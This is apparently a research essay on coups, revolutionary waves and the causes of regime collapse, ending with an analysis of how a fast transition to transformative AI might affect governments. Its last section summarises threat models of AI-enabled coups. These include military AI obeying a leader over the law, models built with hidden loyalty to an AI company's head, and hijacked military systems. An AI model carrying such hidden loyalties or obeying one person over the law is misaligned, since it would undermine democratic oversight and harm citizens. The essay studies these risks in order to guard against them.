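Gunitsky also counts the waves of democratization after the two world wars as vertical. Vertical waves are powerful but often recede when the great powers lose interest. After the Soviet collapse, Western donors pressed African autocrats to hold elections. By the mid-1990s that pressure was fading, and many rulers had learned how to win the elections they held.

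It is hard to say how far a great power's decline is an outside cause of regime change in other countries. An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Gunitsky's book *Aftershocks* discusses whether domestic reforms can cause such shocks as well as result from them. Gorbachev's domestic reforms weakened the Soviet Union, so the revolutions of 1989 may be partly a case of one regime's troubles spreading to its dependents.

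### 1848, 1989 and 2011

The table compares three famous waves. The 1848 column covers France and the 21 other European states and territories that Weyland lists in *Making Waves*. The counts after five years involve some judgment.

| | 1848 | 1989 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places counted | 22 in Europe | 6 Soviet allies in Eastern Europe | 6 Arab countries with mass uprisings |
| Time to spread | Under 4 weeks, from Paris to Copenhagen | Over 6 months, from Poland's election to Romania's revolution | 2 months, from Ben Ali's fall to Syria's uprising |
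| Old regime gone after five years | 4 | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Clearly freer after five years | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The four in 1848 were France, Denmark, Piedmont and the Netherlands. France had become an empire under Napoleon III by 1853, while the other three kept their monarchies but adopted lasting constitutions. All six communist regimes had gone by the end of 1994, and East Germany had become part of a democratic Germany.

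Of the six Arab countries, only Tunisia was a democracy in early 2016, and it later ceased to be one. Libya and Yemen had civil wars and rival governments. Egypt is harder to classify, because the army removed an elected president in 2013 and its former chief took his place. Bahrain's monarchy survived. Bashar al-Assad was still fighting for control of Syria, where rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Including countries with smaller protests, such as Morocco and Jordan, would make the 2011 wave look even less successful.

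### Why fast revolts often fail

Weyland argues that revolts spread fastest when people misjudge their chances of success. News that a crowd has overthrown a king is vivid, so people give it too much weight (the availability heuristic). They also see a resemblance between that king and their own ruler and conclude from a single case that they can do the same (the representativeness heuristic). In 1848, crowds from Baden to Berlin drew this conclusion within days or weeks. But the rulers there still controlled their armies, and most withdrew their early concessions after recovering from the shock.

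Mass parties and trade unions later slowed the spread of political upheaval. Their leaders had better information and more political experience than most of their followers, and they could wait for a good opportunity. After the Russian revolutions of 1917, party and union leaders elsewhere in Europe held back unrest until the war was ending. Weyland finds that revolts in 1848 took about a tenth of a year to spread and raised countries' Polity scores by only about one point on average. The wave of 1917–1919 took more than a year and raised scores by four points. The wave in South America in the 1970s and 1980s took about five years and raised them by 11 points.

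In *The Arab Spring* (2012), Weyland applied the argument to the 2011 uprisings. Arab governments had prevented strong independent organizations from developing, so ordinary people had to judge for themselves whether Ben Ali's fall meant their own ruler could fall too. In Kuran's terms, they may have overestimated how many others would join and underestimated how much force the state would use.

The pattern is not entirely regular. By Weyland's own figures, the revolts of 1830 spread more slowly than those of 1848 and achieved even less. Denmark alone accounts for nearly half of the net gain in 1848. The South American figures also include successful second attempts in Bolivia and Chile, whereas the European figures stop in 1850.

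The 1989 wave is a larger problem for the view that haste makes revolutions fail, because it was fast and succeeded even though communist governments had suppressed independent organizations for decades. Berman (2016), in *Making Democratic Waves*, attributes its success partly to Soviet withdrawal and partly to agreement among the opposition about what they wanted. The revolutionaries of 1848 disagreed about democracy, social reform and the rights of national minorities, so better organization might only have made their fights bloodier. Disagreement seems a better explanation than haste for what happened after a ruler had given way.

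Rulers who have not yet faced a revolt also learn from those who have. Between 2000 and 2005, protests over rigged elections brought down governments in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Other rulers in the region restricted foreign-funded groups and set up their own youth movements. Gunitsky notes that similar protests then failed to bring down governments in Azerbaijan, Belarus, Iran and Russia.

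### The youth-led protests of 2024–2026

In July 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against a quota that reserved 30% of government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Security forces killed hundreds of people. The army eventually refused to keep shooting, and on August 5 Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India. The army chief announced her departure but did not take her place. Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the students had proposed, led an interim government until the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won an election in February 2026.

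Nepal's prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned on September 9, 2025, one day after police killed 19 people at protests against a social media ban. Crowds set fire to the parliament building the day he resigned. Soldiers took control of the streets, and the army chief held talks with young protesters, many of whom had discussed possible leaders on the chat platform Discord. Their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister, and an election followed in March 2026.

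In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began on September 25, 2025. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government four days later, but the protests continued. On October 11 an army unit called CAPSAT, which had helped Rajoelina take power in 2009, joined the demonstrators. Rajoelina fled. Parliament voted to impeach him on October 14, and just afterward Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT announced that the army was taking power. Randrianirina became president three days later.

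Soldiers decided the outcome in all three countries but kept power only in Madagascar. Madagascar is probably the only case that would count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's rules, though all three could count as irregular removals.

Some evidence suggests that protesters copied each other across borders. Indonesian protesters in August 2025 flew a pirate flag from the Japanese comic *One Piece*, and versions of it soon appeared in Nepal and Madagascar. This shows that young people were watching each other, though they might have protested anyway over jobs, corruption and power cuts. Many similar movements did not bring down a leader. Kenya's president, William Ruto, withdrew a tax bill in 2024 and stayed in office. Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, replaced several ministers in 2025 and also stayed in office. Morocco's king promised more spending on health and education.

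Researchers disagree about whether protests spread across borders. Dawn Brancati and Adrián Lucardi found no evidence that pro-democracy protests do, according to Houle and Kayser's *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization* (2019). But Miller, Joseph and Ohl found in *Are Coups Really Contagious?* (2018) that events driven by large crowds do spread.

### Coups in Africa since 2020

Miller and colleagues found little evidence that coups spread across borders. They used extreme bounds analysis, which tries every combination of a set of reasonable choices about controls and timing, so that the result doesn't depend on any one model. In all, they ran nearly 1.2 million models. They argue that earlier studies mistook clustering and common shocks for contagion. People can learn from a foreign revolution that crowds are stronger than they thought, but officers learn less from a foreign coup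 about whether their own colleagues will join a plot.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Africa after the study appeared. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020 and 2021, Guinea and Sudan in 2021, Burkina Faso twice in 2022, Niger and Gabon in 2023, and Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. That is ten successful coups in just over five years, not counting Chad, where a general took over in 2021 after his father, the president, died in battle.

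Officers could have learned from these coups that the penalties were bearable. The West African bloc ECOWAS imposed heavy sanctions on Mali but lifted the main ones in 2022. It threatened to invade Niger in 2023 but did not. The juntas of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger then formed a defense pact, which made outside intervention against any of them riskier.

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger share a jihadist insurgency, and civil war makes coup attempts more common even without a coup next door. Gabon's coup followed a disputed election, and Madagascar's followed mass protests. The burst of coups shows that something raised the risk in several countries, but not whether it was imitation. Contagion is most plausible in the Sahel, where each junta made the next one safer.

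A coup could encourage plotters abroad but also prompt rulers there to protect themselves, so the number of later coups may not change much even if plotters are imitating one another. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster found in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects* that between 1976 and 2005 leaders copied defenses against coups, such as rival armed forces, from countries with similar coup histories. Within hours of Gabon's coup, the presidents of Cameroon and Rwanda announced changes to their military leadership.

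### What waves do to conditional rates

Whatever causes them, waves mean that a study has less evidence than its number of cases suggests. If country-years come in groups of *m* neighbors that share a crisis, and the correlation between their outcomes is *r*, the number of independent observations is roughly

actual number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

With groups of six and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2, so 140 coups provide as much information as 70 independent ones. In the invented example where crises tripled the coup rate, the 95% range for the relative risk would widen from 2.2–4.2 to about 1.9–4.8. Many analyses, including Houle and colleagues' main models, account for correlation between years in the same country but not between neighboring countries in the same year. Research on the waves themselves has a tiny sample, since *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018)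 identifies only 13 in more than two centuries.

Contagion can also make a crisis look less dangerous than it is. Suppose that 20 of the 80 coups outside crises in that example were copies of coups in countries in crisis. Without them, the ordinary rate would be 0.75% instead of 1%, and the relative risk would be 4 instead of 3. The usual comparison understates the risk because it includes the copied coups in the ordinary rate.

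The average rate at which governments fall is a poor guide to how many might fall together. If 20 governments each have an independent 5% chance of falling every year, five or more will fall in the same year only about once in 390 years. If instead the risk is 2% in nine years out of ten and 32% in the tenth, when a wave of revolutions or coups arrives, the average is still 5%, but five or more will fall in the same year about once every 12 years.

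## Reverse causation and selection in the estimates

A coup can cause an economic slump as well as result from one. After a coup, investors withhold money, donors suspend aid and foreign governments impose sanctions. If a coup and a slump happen in the same year, yearly data cannot show which came first.

### Coups that cause slumps

*Political Fragility* (Aya and Tucker, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses Powell and Thyne's list to study growth around coup attempts from 1970 to 2023. The economy shrank in 32% of country-years with an attempt and 16% of those without one, so the odds of an attempt were about 2.5 times as high in years when the economy shrank as in other years.

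But Aya and Tucker also estimate that a coup attempt lowers growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year. If growth rates followed a bell curve with an average of 3.7%, subtracting 2.3 points from each would raise the share of years in which the economy shrank from 16% to about 35%. The damage from coups could therefore explain the whole gap, even if slumps never caused a coup.

The estimate gives more weight to the country-years without coups that most resembled those with coups. Average life expectancy, for example, was 56 years in the country-years with coups and 67 in those without, but reweighting lowered the second figure to 57. This method can only account for things that researchers have measured. If an unmeasured bank panic in March shrank the economy and provoked a coup in November, the estimate would count the slump as an effect of the coup. Growth was lower in the year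 of a coup even when the coup came in the second half of the year and had less time to reduce that year's output, so some of the slump probably came before the coup.

Sanctions are better evidence that coups damage the economy, because foreign governments often impose them in response to a coup. Growth was 1.4 percentage points lower in the year of a coup without financial sanctions and 4.3 points lower with them, though some of this difference may arise because foreign governments sanction the most disruptive coups.

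Most studies of what causes coups try to avoid reverse causation by using growth from the year before. In countries that had coups, growth averaged 2.7% in the year before one and 4.0% in calmer periods, so some economic weakness comes first. But an earlier coup may have caused that weakness. In sub-Saharan Africa, 36 of the 148 country-years with a coup had another coup in the year before or after. If one coup causes a slump and another coup follows a year later, the slump will seem to have caused the second coup.

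Several studies cited by Goemans found that fear of a coup can also slow growth before any coup is attempted. Both problems make recessions look more dangerous to regimes than they are.

*Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson, 2016) compares successful coups with failed ones, because countries where soldiers try to seize power probably have similar problems, and luck often helps decide who wins. In Spain in 1981, for example, plotters gave up soon after King Juan Carlos denounced them. Where a coup overthrew a relatively democratic government, success lowered growth in income per head by as much as 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade, which would leave people 10% to 12% poorer than if the coup had failed. It also made severe economic crises more likely. Aya and Tucker cite Bjørnskov (2022), who similarly found that coups leading to autocracy contributed to economic crises between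 1950 and 2019.

In autocracies, Meyersson found that successful coups had only small and uncertain economic effects, some of them positive, while Aya and Tucker found that coups did lasting damage. The two results are compatible if failed coups also hurt the economy. Meyersson compared successful coups with failed ones, which cancels out any harm common to both, whereas Aya and Tucker compared all attempts with years without one.

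Defaults raise the same problem. According to PoliSciData, Patrick Shea and Paul Poast found in *Leaders and Default* (2020) that an irregular change of leader more than quadrupled the odds of a default. Quadrupling the odds would raise a 2% chance of default in an ordinary year to about 7.5%. Shea and Poast suggest that leaders who take power this way expect a short time in office, so they care less about future borrowing, and that the upheaval makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

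*Tax Revolts and Sovereign Defaults* describes a model in which a revolt can lead to default by bringing to power a party that is more willing to default. This is another reason to doubt Lvovskiy and Shakhnov's large estimate for domestic defaults, which is based on yearly data.

### Leaders who choose war

Leaders often choose whether to fight, so leaders at war may already have differed from leaders at peace. In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans studied 1,364 leaders between 1919 and 1992. They jointly estimated how the risk of losing office affected a leader's chance of starting an international crisis and how the risk of a crisis affected the chance of losing office. Leaders who were more likely to lose office started fewer crises, contrary to the old idea that weak leaders start wars to distract the public.

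That study did not separate elections from coups. Chiozza and Goemans separated them in their later book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, and found that leaders who feared forcible removal started more conflicts, while those who feared ordinary removal started fewer. A president who expects to lose an election can usually retire safely, and losing a war could jeopardize that. A dictator who expects a coup may face prison or death anyway, and can use a war to send disloyal troops to the front.

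Idi Amin probably started a war because he was already losing control of his army. In 1978 he was purging his inner circle, and two of his best regiments revolted after their patron, the vice president, had a suspicious car accident. Survivors of the revolt fled into Tanzania, and Amin sent soldiers after them. Tanzanian troops later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no fighting, and concluded that Amin's men had executed them as mutineers. A simple comparison of war and peace would count Amin's defeat by Tanzania as a case of war bringing down a ruler, although his own army might have overthrown him without it.

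A hypothetical example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that 100 leaders each face a 10% yearly chance of a coup and 900 face a 2% chance. If 20% of the endangered leaders and 5% of the others start wars, and war does not change anyone's risk, coups will remove 4.5% of the leaders at war and 2.7% of those at peace. War would seem to raise the risk by two thirds. If war actually halved every leader's risk, the same comparison would show a reduction of only about 17%.

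For ordinary removal, the bias is in the opposite direction. Leaders who are likely to lose an election tend to avoid war, which makes war look safer for leaders than it is.

If leaders who started conflicts were already in more danger of forcible removal, war may have protected them even more than the records suggest. Their lower risk of regular removal is weaker evidence that war protects leaders, because many of them may have faced little risk of it before the conflict. Leaders also choose when to fight and whom to attack, so neither result applies to a leader who is forced into a war.

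Leaders at war may also differ from other leaders in temperament. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation* finds that hawks are more likely than doves to start a crisis, though less so when leaders are at high risk of removal. It also argues that the public prefers hawks when it faces a foreign threat. Some leaders may therefore do well in wartime because they are hawks.

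### Rulers who see trouble coming

As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue, rulers who expect a coup or revolt often act to prevent it. These precautions make shocks look less dangerous than they would be if rulers did nothing.

Suppose the yearly chance of a coup is 3% in ordinary times and 10% in a recession if the ruler does nothing. If 60 of 100 rulers in a recession take precautions that bring their risk back to 3%, the average risk in a recession is 5.8%. A researcher would find a relative risk of 1.9, although it would have been 3.3 without the precautions. The lower figure is correct for rulers who have the time and money to protect themselves, but too low for a shock that arrives without warning or empties the treasury.

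Precautions also complicate the evidence on defaults. *Hungry for Change* (2016) argues that autocrats who fear urban unrest may default on their debts rather than end policies that keep food cheap. If so, a default may harm the economy while freeing money for the cheap food that helps prevent unrest. The small average effect of foreign default on leaders could be the net result of these opposing effects.

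### Errors in the figures

Growth figures for poor countries often disagree, and Kim suspected that errors in them make the effect of growth on coups look too small. Random errors in growth figures make estimates of the effect of coups on growth less precise but do not shrink them. A few extreme figures can still have a large influence. When Aya and Tucker replaced growth rates below −4.1% or above 11.1% with the nearer limit, the estimated loss of growth in the year of a coup fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.5. When they dropped those years, it fell to 1.2. Some of the extreme figures are probably mistakes, but others must be real collapses, so the smaller estimates are not necessarily better.

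The choice of coup list also affects the estimate. Marshall and Marshall's list counts a coup as successful only if the new leaders hold power for at least a month. It has 306 usable cases, compared with 251 country-years in Powell and Thyne's. With Marshall and Marshall's list, the estimated damage was 1.6 points.

Errors may not be random, either. A government in trouble may exaggerate growth, and one that is collapsing may publish no figures. Both would hide some of the slumps that came before coups.

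### Three million models

Researchers also disagree about what to control for. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) reviewed 42 studies of the causes of coups. Even the most common factor, income per head, appeared in fewer than 80% of them. This freedom to choose controls can exaggerate published effects, because researchers may be tempted to report the models that give significant results. If a factor has no effect and a researcher tests it in 20 independent models, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5% level. Models that use the same data are not independent, so the true chance would be lower.

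Gassebner and colleagues used extreme bounds analysis, the method that Miller and colleagues used to study whether coups spread. They tested 66 proposed causes using monthly records from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. They started with a few common factors, such as growth and past coups, and added every combination of up to three others, which took more than three million regressions. They then pooled the estimates for each factor and measured how much of the distribution fell on one side of zero. A factor passed if this share was above 90%. The lowest possible share is 50%, where the estimates favor neither direction.

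| Factor | Comparing countries in the same region | Comparing each country with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the year before | 96% | 93% |
| Any past coup | over 99% | 68% |
| Government crises | 99% | 99% |
| Purges | 94% | 95% |
| Civil war | below 90% | 96% |
| Security of property rights | 91% | 95% |
| Income per head | 70% | 80% |
| Democracy | 62% | 53% |

Slow growth passed both tests, but its effect was modest. The average estimates imply that a seven-point fall in growth raises the yearly chance of a coup attempt by about 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points. That is an increase of 20% to 25% over the average rate in Powell and Thyne's records, but only about a tenth of the effect that Kim found using weather.

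A past coup predicted further coups in comparisons between countries, but not in comparisons of the same country over time. This may be because some countries have lasting traits that make them prone to coups. The comparison over time is also weak, because each country can have a first coup only once. The time since the last coup still helped predict the next one within a country, so a recent coup may itself raise the risk of another.

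Some of the factors that passed may be results of coups. The records of purges, strikes and riots are annual, so they do not show whether they came before or after a coup in the same year. In Turkey in 2016, for example, the largest purge followed the coup attempt. Governments that used more repression also had more coups, but rulers may use repression because they already expect a coup.

Anticipation could also explain why dividing the army into rival forces showed no link with fewer coups. If the rulers in most danger do this most often, their higher initial risk could hide any reduction it brings.

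Controlling for unrest can create the opposite problem. If a recession leads to strikes and the strikes make a coup more likely, a model that controls for strikes will leave out part of the recession's effect.

Estimating millions of models cannot remove a bias that they all share. Gassebner and colleagues accept this and say that their results show correlation, not causation.

### Forecasts and causes

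A biased association can still be useful for forecasting. An insurer trying to predict which countries are most likely to have a coup next year should consider past coups, whatever the reason for the link. But judging whether a first coup would make a stable country more prone to further coups requires an estimate of the causal effect.

A slump can predict a coup without causing it. Suppose investors take their money out of a country when they hear rumors of a plot, and this causes a slump but has no effect on the plotters. Say coups follow 10% of these slumps and 2% of other years. A forecaster who sees such a slump should raise the estimated risk from 2% to 10%. But a slump caused by a drought would leave the risk at 2%, and a foreign loan that restored growth after investors had fled would leave it at 10%.

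The forecast can also stop working. If the government banned people from moving money abroad, rumors of a plot would no longer cause a slump, so the forecaster would lose that warning.

A new kind of shock could reduce incomes without any plot or rumor causing the drop, so the 10% figure would be a poor guide to its effects. Studies based on droughts or world prices would be a better guide, but only if the new shock would affect soldiers and citizens in similar ways.

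## Which past shocks most resemble a fast transition to transformative AI

No past shock combined rapid growth with a lasting fall in demand for human work across the whole economy, but some came closer than others. Six features help compare them: how fast the change comes, whether states compete over it, whether the economy grows, whether demand for labor falls, whether a few people or companies get most of the income, and whether governments face pressure to take emergency measures.

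### What a fast transition might look like

Of the features of a fast AI transition, speed has the best recent evidence. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. Its original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. If the four-month doubling continued, time horizons would grow eightfold in a year.

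The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error that large would shift the date when models reach a given task length by only about five months.

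Work inside AI companies is messier than these tests. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap held steady and time horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag behind the tests by more than a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay could be longer. Models are also weaker at judgment than at coding. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

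AI is already speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and calculates that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

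In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's finding concerns only the automation of AI research. AI may improve more slowly in other fields, where useful data are harder to collect. If Tadepalli is right, governments and voters would have longer to adapt than if Lifland and colleagues are right, in which case most of the change could happen within one presidential term.

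The evidence on the other features is thinner. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to stop hiring junior office workers, then lay off existing staff from the bottom up, often using a recession as the occasion. They cite a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over more tasks. In another version of the model, wages later recover because some tasks stay hard to automate. The first surveys show no general revolt by workers exposed to AI. Lall, for example, found that those in Western Europe leaned toward the mainstream right.

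Income could also become very concentrated. In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that by April 2025 only three companies had ever held the top score on a well-known test of difficult science questions. They expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers further. Rivalry between states is already visible. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. Pressure for emergency measures has also begun, with Lifland and colleagues calling for an urgent pause or slowdown.

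### Scoring the past shocks

In the table, 2 means that a shock strongly resembled the expected AI transition on that feature, 1 means that it partly did, and 0 means that it hardly did. The scores are judgments based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Shock | Speed | Growth | Less demand for labor | Concentrated income | Rivalry | Emergency pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil windfall | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
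| War between states | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Labor-saving machines | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Recession or financial collapse | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Phones and social media | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The simple total gives all six features equal weight, which seems wrong. Wars and emergencies usually end, but a lasting fall in the value of labor would permanently change what rulers need from their people, and so would a new source of income that doesn't depend on them. If those two features count double, oil windfalls and labor-saving machines come first with 8 points each. War and epidemics follow with 6, then recessions and communication technology with 5.

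War also ranks below the first two because a major war makes a government need more soldiers and workers, while AI could make it need fewer. War is a better guide to what happens if the transition leads to a conflict than to the transition itself.

The shocks that most resemble a fast transition to transformative AI were not necessarily the most dangerous. Oil windfalls mostly helped autocrats tighten their control, with no clear effect on democracies, and machines led to riots and changed how people voted. If AI had the same effects, we should expect harsher autocracies and angrier voters more than a wave of coups. But oil states still needed workers, and the government of nineteenth-century England did not live off a windfall. AI could combine job losses with a government windfall, which could be worse than either alone because people who had lost their jobs would face a government that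 no longer relied on their taxes.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI would act like oil wealth, weakening the incentive to invest in people. Governments and companies make these investments partly because they profit from what people produce. A state that taxes wages, for example, gains from good schools, reliable courts and new businesses. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, it would no longer profit from supporting these things, and people without earnings would have little power to demand them. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that many economists see in oil states.

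They think the effect would be stronger than with oil. Because AI, unlike oil, cannot run out, a government would have one less reason to develop other industries. Oil states also still need people to staff ministries and serve in the army, and AI could replace those workers and soldiers too.

Their proposed warning sign is a change in where a government's money comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes averaged 11.5% of revenue across the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%. If all other revenue stayed the same, corporate taxes in the average OECD country would have to grow 3.3-fold to match oil's share in Norway and 23-fold to match its share in Saudi Arabia.

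But total revenue matters too, because corporate taxes' share of it can rise without any windfall. If lost jobs halved all other revenue, from 88.5 to about 44, corporate taxes would need to grow only 1.7-fold, from 11.5 to 19, to make up 30% of the total. The government would look like Norway's by this measure, but its revenue would have fallen from 100 to 63. That would be closer to a fiscal crisis, and the government might have trouble paying its police.

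Drago and Laine also cite the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where most people are very poor despite an estimated $24 trillion of minerals. The example is weak evidence because those minerals bring in no revenue while they are still in the ground, and years of war could explain the poverty.

Their comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is more useful because it shows how similar windfalls can have very different results. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt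 buy support with public services.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI. Surveillance could find the organizers of a revolt early, and armed drones could defeat it. A ruler who granted benefits under threat could also take them away once the threat passed. The objection is good, but it relies on AI's effect on policing and war, since oil income alone never made revolt impossible. Libyans, for example, revolted in 2011.

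The analogy with oil is weakest on who receives the money. Before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept a large part of the profit, oil had much less political effect. Private companies own the leading AI models today, and most countries have no leading developer to tax. Their governments could tax local businesses that use AI, but would have no claim on most of the developers' profits. For many countries, AI might be more like imported oil than oil discovered at home.

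Competition could also keep those profits small. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson expects American companies to compete to sell AI abroad, which would lower its price and leave more of the gains to the people and businesses that use it. According to Forethought's report, however, AI has some features of a natural monopoly, because building a model is very expensive and serving each extra customer is cheap. The intelligence curse is much more likely if one or two companies can set the price.

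Elections are another limit. Drago and Laine say that powerful organizations care about people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. AI could remove the financial reason while voters kept the power to dismiss the government. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic avoided the harm. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to break the resource curse.

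The resource curse itself is also disputed. Smith and Waldner found that the link between oil and long-lived autocracies disappeared once they accounted for survivorship bias. The intelligence curse is therefore a plausible account of rulers' incentives, and its best historical support comes from countries that are already autocratic.

### War, financial collapse and emergency rule

AI could also endanger governments indirectly, by triggering an older kind of shock such as war. A state might start a war because it expected a rival to gain a lasting military lead. Forethought argues in its report that very rapid progress could let one country dominate all others, which would give its rivals this motive.

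A financial collapse could happen for two almost opposite reasons. If AI earned much less than investors expected, companies that had borrowed to build data centers might default. If AI worked as well as its developers hope, office workers who lost their jobs might stop paying their mortgages. The first risk would be greatest if the transition were slow.

Emergency rule could follow either shock, or a serious accident or attack involving AI. Emergency rule could also make a later seizure of power easier. According to the report, heads of state could use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly, with little oversight.

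Each of these shocks needs its own probability. The table illustrates this for a five-year transition. The last column shows the extra risk from each shock, measured in ordinary years' worth of risk. It equals the chance of the shock × its length in years × (the multiplier − 1).

| Shock | Chance in five years (guess) | Length in years (guess) | Multiplier (past records) | Extra ordinary years of risk |
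|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial collapse and slump | 30% | 2 | 3 | 1.20 |
| Emergency rule | 50% | 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Lost war | 1% | 1 | 9 | 0.08 |

On these numbers, the five years would carry about as much risk as seven ordinary years, an average multiplier of 1.4. A lost war is by far the most dangerous shock, but it adds the least risk because it is so unlikely. If its chance were 10%, it would add 0.8 ordinary years' worth of risk, slightly more than emergency rule.

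The multipliers measure different outcomes. The one for slumps measures democratic breakdown, the one for emergencies measures the start of democratic decline, and the one for lost wars measures the exile, imprisonment or death of leaders. The emergency multiplier may also partly reflect leaders who already wanted more power. The calculation treats the shocks as separate, although a lost war would probably also bring a slump and an emergency.

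### Why rich, old democracies might hold

Rich, long-established democracies have survived nearly every shock so far. Democracy survived the Depression in Britain, Sweden and the United States. Records from 1950 to 1990 cover 736 country-years of democracy above Argentina's 1975 income level, and no democracy broke down in any of them. Few regimes fell as a direct result of the 2008 financial crisis, and democracies mostly recovered from the emergency measures of the Covid-19 pandemic.

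These countries also have habits and institutions that could help with a new kind of shock. Voters can replace a government that handles AI badly, courts can block illegal orders, and competent officials can get money to people who lose their jobs. A rich country whose economy is growing also has more to share out. Recessions are the shocks that most clearly raise the risk of democratic breakdown, and a fast transition might bring growth instead.

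Davidson accepts much of this. In the interview, he says mature democracies are quite robust to military coups. He is less confident that they can resist an elected leader who dismantles the checks on the office, citing Venezuela and Hungary. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades before Hugo Chávez took office. Hungary was richer than Argentina had been in 1975, though its democracy was young. The steep recent fall in the United States' democracy score is another reason for caution, even though its democracy has not broken down.

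The record also contains no case in which a rich democracy stopped needing most of its adults as workers, taxpayers, officials or soldiers, and that is the change that matters most here. The survival of rich democracies through past shocks is therefore good evidence about recessions and epidemics, but weaker evidence about a period in which that need disappears.

### Coups without human supporters

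Forethought's report argues that advanced AI could remove the main obstacle to a coup, the plotters' need for other people. In the interview, Davidson explains this obstacle using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other, so they try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and important buildings to convince the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded. This rarely works in a mature democracy, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

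Machines could replace those soldiers. If robots and drones fully replaced a state's troops and obeyed one person, that person would not have to persuade anyone. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed even if only 10% of the military systems were secretly loyal to the plotters, as long as the other 90% did nothing during the confusion.

The report describes several ways this could happen. A president might insist, as commander in chief, that military AI obey presidential orders even when they conflict with the law. The head of an AI company might have its models build a hidden loyalty into later models, including those that design weapons. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over military systems that were otherwise sound. A company or official could use automated factories to build weapons in secret.

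The same change could help an elected leader who never uses force. Today, officials can delay an illegal order, refuse it or tell a journalist about it. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI would no longer face those checks, and would also have enough labor to monitor opponents and prosecute them for minor offenses.

History gives this argument some support, because people's refusal to carry out orders has decided many crises. The Petrograd garrison joined the crowds in 1917, Bangladesh's army stopped shooting at protesters in 2024, and some of the soldiers sent to South Korea's parliament that December hesitated. Each outcome might have been different if machines had carried out the orders.

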